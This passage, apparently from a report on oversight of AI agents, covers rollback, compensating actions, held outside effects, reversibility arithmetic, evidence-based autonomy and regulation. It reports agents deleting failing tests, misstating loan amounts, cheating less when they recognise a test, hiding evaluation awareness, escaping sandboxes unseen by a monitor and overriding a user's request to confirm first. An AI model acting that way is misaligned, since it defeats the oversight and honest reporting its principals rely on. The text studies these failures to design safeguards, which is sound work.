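The simplest kind of undo is to put everything back as it was. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does this while an agent is working. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves both the agent's context, meaning the text the model is working from, and the files in its workspace. If the agent concludes that it can't make progress, it can go back:

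1. It chooses an earlier point from a list that summarises what happened after each one.
2. It writes a note about what it has learned, such as an approach that failed.
3. The software restores the files and the context from that point, without running the earlier steps again.
4. It adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy images and then generate a catalogue. Six of the image files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on from there made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment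 before it ran the program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of agents built on GPT-5.4 from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs with and without the ability to go back. Fifteen succeeded with it and four without it. The gain was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

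Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring none. When the researchers returned the agent's context to an earlier point but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent, well below the rate for continuing without restoring anything. This was presumably because the agent's context no longer matched the files.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried an automated reviewer that refused unsafe-looking actions before they ran. With a smaller model, this did about as well as carrying on, but with GPT-5.4 it did markedly worse. The test counted completed tasks, not harm prevented, so this isn't evidence against prior review as a protection. The main results also depended on the test software telling the agent, after each failed attempt, which requirement it had missed, and ordinary users may not provide that help.

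Restoring a saved state helps only if the mistake happened after the state was saved. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note about the failed attempt may help with some of these, if the agent has understood why it failed.

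AgentRewind also can't reverse anything outside the workspace, such as a network request. If the invoice agent pays a supplier and then returns to an earlier state, the money is still gone. The restored agent may have no record of the payment. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that an agent using current systems of this kind can make the same payment again.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

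When an effect has left the workspace, the agent has to take a new action to counter it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. Each operation has a compensating action, and the software records which operations depend on which. If a flight booking fails, for example, the software uses this record to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings for the same trip.

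If step 4 of a task fails, the software compensates for step 3, then step 2, then step 1. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is buying varnish:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside £840 of the monthly budget | Release the £840 |
| 2 | Pay the supplier £840 | Get a refund |
| 3 | Mark the order as paid | Mark the order as cancelled |
| 4 | Book the delivery | None, because this step failed |

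The supplier turns out to have no varnish, so the agent can't book a delivery. It marks the order as cancelled, gets the refund and only then releases the budget. If it released the budget first, another agent could spend the £840 before the firm got it back. The sequence matters because later steps usually rely on earlier ones.

The refund may fail too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* advises developers to write compensating steps that software can safely repeat. If the connection drops during a refund request, the agent should be able to send the request again without claiming the refund twice. The system also has to keep the information it needs for the refund, even if it crashes halfway through.

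Even a successful compensation rarely restores the original state exactly. The reference site Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the record. It also notes that once a letter is in the post, the sender can only phone the customer and ask them to ignore it. A lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Compensating Transactions* lists firing a missile among the actions with no complete compensation.

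Compensating actions can cause damage of their own. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe a refund that reverses a reservation after part of the order that depended on it has shipped. Their software refuses a compensating action if other work still depends on the step it would cancel. It also stops an agent from "repairing" a problem by removing the evidence, such as by deleting the tests that failed, which could leave a reviewer with no sign of the problem.

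### Holding outside effects until the end

Another approach lets the agent finish its work but delays anything that would affect the outside world. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this to catch harmful combinations of permitted steps, like the emailed summary of the customer list. In their example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call staff that could disclose the key.

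Cordon treats the whole task as one unit. It puts file changes in a temporary copy, which the agent can read and build on but nobody else can see. It puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each result came from. At the end, it checks the files, the outbox, the agent's authority and these connections together. If everything passes, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages. If not, it discards the changes and cancels the messages. It can also keep a message in the outbox until a person approves it.

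Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect when there was no protection. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on individual tool calls, prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so this result doesn't mean it would stop nearly everything in practice. Holding effects did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work on two standard benchmarks.

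In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed step's local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. The ordinary restore command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could not continue correctly in any trial.

Holding effects is a form of prior approval. The agent finishes the job before anyone decides whether it should go ahead, but nothing happens for the people outside until the effects are released. When the finance manager reads the outbox and releases twelve payments, she is approving them in advance, with the advantage that she can look at the prepared payments instead of a plan. Kung and Robinson's private copies worked in much the same way.

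The method has a practical limit when the rest of a task depends on a reply. A supplier can't answer an email that is still in the outbox, so someone has to release the email early or divide the task in two. Once Cordon has released a message, it can record what happened and help with compensation, but it can't take the message back.

The check before release can also rely on a false description. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested a simulated lending agent with a system that allows a payment only after recording the decision that permits it. In one test, the model approved six loans above the lender's limit. An unprotected agent paid all six, while Janus paid none. In two stress tests, Arslan replaced the model's decisions with automatic approval. Janus again refused every loan that openly exceeded the limit, but it paid four loans in one test and three in the other for which the model had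 entered a lower amount than the customer requested.

### What the invoice agent can take back

The invoice agent's mistakes differ a great deal in how far anyone can reverse them.

| Mistake | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A rude draft to a supplier | Delete it | Nothing |
| A payment of £800 too much to a regular supplier | Ask for a refund or a credit | Extra entries in the accounts and a period without the money |
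| A payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to recover it | Anything up to the full loss |
| A supplier's bank records sent to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them and warn the supplier | The stranger's knowledge and any copies |

The software could estimate how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have an expert label each tool by how well another action could reverse it. A tool scores close to 1 if its effect can be reversed exactly, less if the reversal loses something, and 0 if it has an external effect, such as sending a message. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, so drafting an email, paying an invoice and disclosing a bank record scores 0 overall, even though the draft is harmless.

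Refusing every action with a low score is a poor policy. In simulated customer service, POLAR refused changes that scored below 0.80. Average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and the stronger models often did worse. Many necessary actions can't be reversed, so asking a person about a low-scoring action would usually make more sense than refusing it. Kang and colleagues built an option to ask the user but did not report a comparison of its results.

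### Comparing the expected losses

The earlier calculation about approving invoices multiplied the chance that an action is harmful (p), the loss if it is (H) and the share of harmful actions that a person catches when asked first (q). It left out the chance of putting mistakes right afterwards, which depends on three more quantities:

- d is the share of harmful actions that someone notices afterwards, while there is still time to act.
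- r is the share of those noticed actions that people can reverse.
- u is the cost of a reversal.

If the agent asks first, the average loss from harmful actions is p(1 − q)H, because only those the person misses go ahead. If it acts first, people reverse a share dr of the harmful actions at a cost of u each, and the rest cost H. The average loss is then p[dr·u + (1 − dr)H]. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking first is better when

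p[qH − dr(H − u)] > the extra cost of asking.

The extra cost is the time and delay of asking, minus the time that a later review would have taken.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume that approval costs £1, as before, and that a later review costs £0.20 per action.

| | Overpaying a regular supplier | Sending bank records to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
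| Loss, H | £800 | £5,000 |
| Caught when asked first, q | 80% | 80% |
| Noticed in time afterwards, d | 90% | 90% |
| Reversible if noticed, r | 90% | 0% |
| Cost of reversal, u | £20 | None possible |
| Average saving from asking first | £0.04 | £20 |
| Extra cost of asking | £0.80 | £0.80 |
| Better order | Act first | Ask first |

For the overpayment, asking first saves 0.005 × [640 − 0.81 × 780], or about £0.04, so acting first is reasonable because a refund is possible. Without any chance of a refund, the saving would be £3.20, and the manager should ask first.

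For the bank records, r is zero, so the second term disappears and the quality of the later review makes no difference. Even if the manager caught only 13.6 per cent of the harmful requests, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, asking first would still save £3.40. Warning the supplier quickly might reduce the £5,000 loss, but asking first would still be worthwhile unless the warning prevented most of it.

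The formula also makes the argument for GoEx more exact. If people are much better at judging results than proposals, d will be higher than q. If the manager would catch only 70 per cent of overpayments on an approval screen, for example, acting first would lose less on average even if asking cost nothing.

If a firm already reviews every action afterwards, also asking for approval first saves pq[H − dr(H − u)]. For the overpayment, that is about £0.67, less than the £1 cost of approval. The true saving is probably lower, because this figure assumes that the later review is as good at finding mistakes that got past approval as it is at finding any others, and mistakes that got past approval are likely to be harder to find.

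### When reversal is less reliable than it looks

The case for acting first on overpayments depends on d and r being high. If the firm could recover fewer than about 68 per cent of the overpayments it noticed, asking first would be better. Recovery may fail if the supplier disputes the amount, uses the money to settle an older bill or goes bankrupt.

Few people have good figures for r. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of its 435 entries covered returning to an earlier state, and that none of those 27 measured recovery. The tests of AgentRewind and Cordon have begun to measure it, but mostly for files, and neither provides an estimate of how often a furniture maker gets its money back.

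**Other people use the result.** Reversal also becomes harder over time. Suppose the agent wrongly marks a customer's order as paid, and another agent sends the table. Correcting the payment record won't bring the table back. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes how a database can cancel a transaction's effects while leaving later, dependent work in place. The result should be consistent, but it may differ from what would have happened without the mistake. The furniture maker could still have to collect the table or chase the customer for payment, and both add to u. In the overpayment example, asking first becomes better once the average reversal costs more than about £207.

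**Reviewers miss things afterwards too.** The same threshold of about 68 per cent applies to d, the share of overpayments that someone notices in time. The experiments on approval prompts measured q, so the manager can't learn d from them. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 72 per cent of failed agent runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but that in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. A human reviewer might do better, especially with time to read the whole record. But if the record understates the size of a loan, as it did in some of Arslan's tests, a reviewer who doesn't check the application will miss the problem too.

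The formula also treats each action separately, but an agent can repeat one mistake all night. Sixty overpayments of £800 come to £48,000, and a small firm may not be able to manage without that money while it waits for refunds, even if every supplier eventually pays it back. Fraudsters can also raise p by looking for payments that go out without approval, and lower r by moving the money quickly. This danger led Povey to exclude finance.

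The furniture maker could still let the agent pay regular suppliers first and review the payments each afternoon, but require approval for payments to any new bank account. It could also limit the agent's total payments between reviews to £3,000, so that if the agent repeats a mistake all night, the firm can afford to wait for the refunds.

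## Extending and withdrawing autonomy on evidence

The afternoon reviews also give the manager evidence about the agent. If she finds no wrong payments for three months, she might raise the £3,000 limit or review only twice a week. If she finds several in a week, she might go back to approving every payment. Many proposals for governing agents work this way. The principal grants a little authority, the agent acts within it, and the results help the principal decide whether to extend, keep or withdraw that authority.

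In this cycle, a payment in June follows the rule the manager wrote in May and gives her evidence to use when she writes the July rule. Authority still comes before action in each round, as long as a person actually makes the next decision.

The evidence can come from work the agent does under supervision. If the manager reviews every payment the agent proposes for the first three months, she can count the ones she rejects. She should count each as a failure even though no money left the account, because the agent would have made the payment without her.

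### Five levels of permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil scheme that rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company permits it to do from A1 to A5. The second rating can't be higher than the first. Reviewers consider the possible damage, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it, and lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system instead of deploying it.

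| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out the task, calling on the agent for single steps | One bounded operation on request | Reads the total off one invoice |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give instructions, decide and act | Recommend | Suggests which invoices to pay |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out several steps, if people approve the actions or can reverse or mitigate them | Prepares payments, which the manager approves |
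| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions | Carry out whole workflows, including irreversible steps | Pays everything within its limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Run an operation without routine supervision | Runs all purchasing under company policy |

The largest change is from A3 to A4, where people stop supervising the steps and rely on goals and limits they set beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

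They give two examples from the company. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil-field reports, which number about 20,000 a year. It could run at A3, but the company only lets it give advice. Nobody can check its answers against an independent source, and a wrong choice of equipment is permanent once the equipment is down the well.

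A system's permission level can rise or fall while its capability rating stays the same. The company could start the data-repair system at A2, move it to A3 once people trust it and have better ways to reverse its work, and return it to A2 if conditions change. This makes demotion an ordinary administrative decision, which helps because people may put off a step that looks like an admission of failure.

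Zheng and colleagues don't say how many successful repairs or how low an error rate would justify giving an agent more autonomy, so "operational confidence" could mean a thousand checked repairs or a month without reported problems. In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, Bara (2026) proposes measurable criteria for moving between reversible levels of autonomy, but has not yet tested the framework in the field.

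### Authority that follows its evidence

If a committee sets an agent's level in January and next meets in April, the evidence behind the level can lapse in February. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes software that adjusts authority as the evidence changes. The principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. Below it, the agent's authority at any moment depends on the evidence that currently supports it, so that

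authority now ⊆ ceiling.

This has the same form as the subset rule for sub-agents, except that the left-hand side can shrink and grow again. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to current conditions. Suppose a firm has tested a trading agent in calm markets. After a severe market disruption, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The software might then cut the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve each order or restrict the agent to recommendations. The agent's authority shrinks even though its model, tools and credentials are unchanged and nobody has edited a policy. The software can give authority back, up to the ceiling, when new or restored evidence supports it.

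Withdrawal also has to apply to actions already under way. The proposal gives the agent's authority a version number that goes up whenever the authority changes. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and its trading limit is then lowered, the version becomes 42. The gate rejects the queued order, which needs a complete new authorisation before it can run. An expiry date set beforehand wouldn't reflect the lower limit.

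The same approach applies to agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools as they learn. Such a change may make the agent better at its job, but it can also invalidate the evidence that justified its authority, so that authority doesn't automatically carry over.

This approach depends on someone recording what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody noted that the invoice agent's trial involved only British suppliers, nothing will prompt the software to react to the first Italian one. So far the software has been tested only in trading, with a simulated broker. It reduced and restored authority and rejected stale orders as intended, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* acknowledges that the tests don't show it prevents harm.

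### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the p at which such a record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

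The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone can't show that. One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an agent that fails once needs about 4,700 runs in total, instead of 3,000, to reach a bound of 1 in 1,000.

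The bound needs to be lower when mistakes cost more. In the earlier example, approving a small invoice cost £1, and approval caught 80 per cent of mistakes, which lost £150 each. Approval is therefore worth its cost only if more than one invoice in 120 is wrong. About 360 payments without a mistake would bring the bound down to that rate. A firm that pays sixty invoices a week would reach that number in six weeks and could then stop approving them.

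The same calculation gives a very different answer for changes to bank details. A phone call to check a change costs £5 and a mistake costs £5,000, so the call is worthwhile unless fewer than one change in 800 is wrong. Showing that the error rate is that low would take 2,400 changes without a mistake, or a hundred years if the firm receives two requests a month. A track record can therefore justify autonomy for frequent actions whose mistakes cost little, but almost never for rare actions whose mistakes cost a lot. Those need some other protection, however well the agent has done so far.

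#### Failures that nobody notices

The manager can count only the failures she notices. If her reviews catch a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If they catch half, she needs 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

That share may also fall over time. Bara argues that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skill to check it, so an experienced reviewer may catch fewer of an agent's mistakes after months without practice. The manager would then see fewer mistakes and might therefore give the agent more autonomy. She could guard against this by adding a few wrong invoices to the records and counting how many her reviews find, much as Anthropic tested its testers by altering permission prompts.

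#### New models, new tools and adversaries

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones. If an agent makes 3,000 payments without an error, but only 30 of them are foreign, the record supports an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 1,000 for payments in general, but only 1 in 10 for foreign payments. Summer Yue's weeks of good results with a test inbox had the same weakness.

A new model can fail in ways the old one didn't, so strictly the count should restart at zero. That seems too harsh for a small update that its developer has tested well, but there is no formula for how much of the old record should still count. One reasonable policy is to lower the agent's limits after each change and restore them after a few hundred clean runs. This works only if the firm knows about the change. Saxena reports in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* that outside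 suppliers can update a model or withdraw a tool, and the institutions that depend on it may not find out until something goes wrong.

A new tool lets an agent take actions for which it has no track record. If an agent could previously only read emails, a record of reading ten thousand without a problem is no evidence of what it would delete.

Adversaries undermine the inference most, because they can change the agent's failure rate. Fraudsters try different invoices until one works, then send more like it, perhaps to every firm that uses the model. They can also wait until a good record has persuaded the manager to raise the limit. For attacks, a long clean record is mostly evidence that nobody has made a serious attempt yet, so the limits at the gate should assume that an attack will eventually succeed.

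### Records built on tests

Collecting three thousand runs in real work takes a long time. Tests are quicker and harm nobody, but they are a substitute only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, and current models often recognise when they are being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor agents are weakening. A Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

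A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic figure on how often this awareness affects behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal workings in records of automated behaviour tests. In 43 per cent of these records, a grading model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

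A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a record from tests that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating on that task by a factor of about five.

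Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

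The bias can run in either direction, so a firm can't simply multiply a test result by some correction. It also can't rely on models to disclose when they have noticed a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an older model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Misbehaviour in a test should be taken seriously even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. Good test results deserve less weight. They can justify starting a trial, but the 3,000 runs should come from real work, with a person approving the actions or with limits tight enough that a failure would be tolerable.

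Even in real work, a clean log can hide failures. In another of UK AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, and the institute had told it to escape with its safeguards off, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does show that the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong with this model than with older ones.

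### Growth that nobody decided

In practice, autonomy often grows without anyone examining the agent's record. Saxena, who works at the Responsible AI Institute, describes a pattern from conversations with banks and payment networks. Their payment agents began by flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. The institutions then dropped some confirmations because the system was reliable, raised thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected new services for new uses. After eighteen months, the agents had the powers of a high-risk system but only the controls of a cautious pilot. According to Saxena, no one had made a bad decision, but no one had actually decided to give the agents that much autonomy.

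The account names no institutions and gives no numbers, and Saxena's institute offers a tool for this very problem. But the mechanism is easy to reproduce with the furniture maker:

| | January | Change | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment without approval | £500 | Doubled in March, after complaints about delays | £1,000 |
| Payments a day | 10 | Doubled in June, for a busy season | 20 |
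| Working days between reviews | 1 | Weekly from September, because reviews found nothing | 5 |
| Most the agent can pay out between reviews | £5,000 | | £100,000 |

Each change looks modest, and a different person may have made each one. Together they multiply the possible loss by twenty, yet nobody at the firm considered whether to trust the agent with £100,000. Bara observes that organisations also find it harder to justify the effort of overseeing an AI system as it becomes more capable, although its mistakes may then do more damage.

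Joshi and colleagues, who call this authority creep, suggest as future work that each threshold be part of the formal policy instead of a software setting. Raising a threshold would then require approval from a higher authority, and the system would log who gave it. This change would stop silent increases, but a finance director could still approve three reasonable-looking requests in a year without considering their combined effect.

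Saxena's remedy is to reclassify the agent's risk whenever its powers, tools or accessible data change materially. This has a similar gap, since each change may be too small to count as material. A firm can close the gap by comparing each request with the last full review rather than the previous setting, and by putting the ceiling on the total. If the owner of the furniture firm had set a maximum of £10,000 between reviews, the March change would have used all of it, and the June change would have needed a new decision.

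### Whether people want agents to ask

Users' own preferences also limit how much autonomy an agent should gain from a good record. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, studied agents that start work without a request and can prepare something quietly, suggest it or carry it out. They showed 30 students and professionals written accounts of agents at work. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it books a sensible session at a free time without asking.

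When the quality of the work was equal, participants preferred the agent that respected the user's wishes in 88.3 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that people mind overreach even when the result is fine, and a firm that counts only wrong payments as failures will miss that kind of overreach. The finding doesn't mean that agents should always ask first, because the question was whether the agent went as far as that user wanted, and some users want an agent to go ahead.

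Trust also fell more than it recovered. On a five-point scale, it dropped by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes and rose by 1.27 when an agent started respecting them again. In one sequence, the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again. Trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate. The same asymmetry applies when judging an agent's reliability from its clean runs, because one failure outweighs many successes when failures are supposed to be rare. The participants were judging invented accounts, so they might react differently to their own agents.

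Agents are not yet good at judging how far to act on their own. When Oh and colleagues tested nine models in simulations, the best, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference only 52.4 per cent of the time. It is therefore safer for the principal to set the level of autonomy and a gate to enforce it than for the agent to infer from a run of approvals that it no longer needs to ask.

In the constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how the company wants them to behave, Anthropic commits to giving Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested; otherwise, good behaviour in tests would be a poor reason for trust. Anthropic does not specify there what failure rate or number of runs would justify more autonomy. It treats giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much more serious step than widening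 what they may do, because people could not take that power back if later evidence showed that granting it was a mistake.

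## What laws, official guidance and developers' rules require first

Principals still mostly decide for themselves how far to extend an agent's autonomy, because few binding rules deal with agents directly. Most official texts on agents are advice, and the oversight requirement in the European Union's AI Act will not apply until December 2027. Some texts set requirements to meet before anyone deploys an agent, while others concern a task or a single action.

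### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and deciding asylum claims, and Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether Article 14 applies depends on how the agent is used. An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally fall under it, but the furniture maker's invoice agent almost certainly wouldn't.

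The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The provider builds oversight measures into the system before sale where technically feasible, or specifies measures for the organisation using the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

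The Act therefore requires the means of oversight to exist first, but it doesn't generally require approval of each decision. A recruitment agent could reject applicants for hours before anyone reviewed its decisions, provided that recruiters could follow its work, reverse a rejection and switch it off. This is close to what Baum and Laux call corrective oversight. It suits rejections better than emails, which nobody can reverse once they are sent. Article 14 also requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider could reasonably conclude that an agent's irreversible actions need prior approval, but the Act leaves that decision to the provider.

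Article 14 requires human approval before action in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a camera image of their face, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

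These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and in August 2028 for Annex I products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent may soon lose that exemption if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

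### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

Singapore has published much more detailed advice on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary and aimed at organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

Before deployment, an organisation should work out how likely and how serious a mistake would be. It should then limit the agent's tools, its freedom to choose its own steps and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. Its advice on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, warns that prompt-level safeguards may be bypassed or "forgotten". The advice also recommends testing the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

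A person generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. A junior clerk who isn't allowed to see the payroll can't authorise an agent to read it. Authority should also expire and, by default, be non-transferable. That default is stricter than the subset rule for chains of agents, because the furniture maker's invoice agent couldn't pass even part of its authority to a timber agent. The firm would have to authorise the timber agent separately or make an exception.

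The organisation sets checkpoints during the task at which a person must approve what the agent does. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the usual length. Users may add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Read literally, these would require the finance manager to approve all sixty of a night's invoices. But the same document describes arrangements in which an agent asks for approval only for payments above a set amount, so the examples seem to be a starting point for the organisation's own list.

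If the agent can't reach its supervisor, or attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse the action by default. An agent that learns at night that a laptop is missing would therefore not erase it unless the firm had already written a rule about erasing laptops.

IMDA also wants organisations to check the people who approve agents' actions. Someone who rejects few requests or responds very quickly may be approving out of habit. But as with coding agents, planting a few bad requests would be a better test.

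#### How companies have applied it

Dayos, a business-automation company, scored each type of request to its IT help desk on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. It used the scores to sort requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms the agent's proposal; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
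| 30% | Corrections to accounts and to links between systems | An engineer approves the proposed fix |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes | People do the work; the agent takes no part |

The third tier lets the firm decide that the agent shouldn't take the action at all, an option that arguments about order tend to leave out. The first tier is more doubtful. Dayos treats every action in it as reversible, but withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't make someone forget a file they have already read.

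Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, grants most of the authority before the task begins. Each month its human resources director issues the payroll agent a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Nobody has to approve individual salaries, but a payroll error that fits within the margin could still get through.

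In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. Permission to edit files ends with the session. Permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so a single click in effect creates a standing rule. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, for example because it also writes an unexpected file.

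### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA and its partner agencies published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which the agencies' countries belong. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

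Under the guidance, the system's designers, not the agent, choose which actions need prior approval. This is sensible for the same reasons that the gate belongs outside the model.

But designers don't know each customer's circumstances. Someone designing an accounting agent can foresee that changes to bank details are dangerous, but not that the furniture maker is in a dispute with its varnish supplier. Singapore's approach leaves the choice to the deploying organisation and its users, who know their own circumstances but may understand the agent less well. The two approaches can be combined if the designer sets a minimum list of actions that need approval and the customer can only add to it.

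The guidance is not legally binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to build defensible records of how they reduced the risks. A court deciding whether a firm had taken reasonable care might well consider such guidance.

### Banks, models and weapons in the United States

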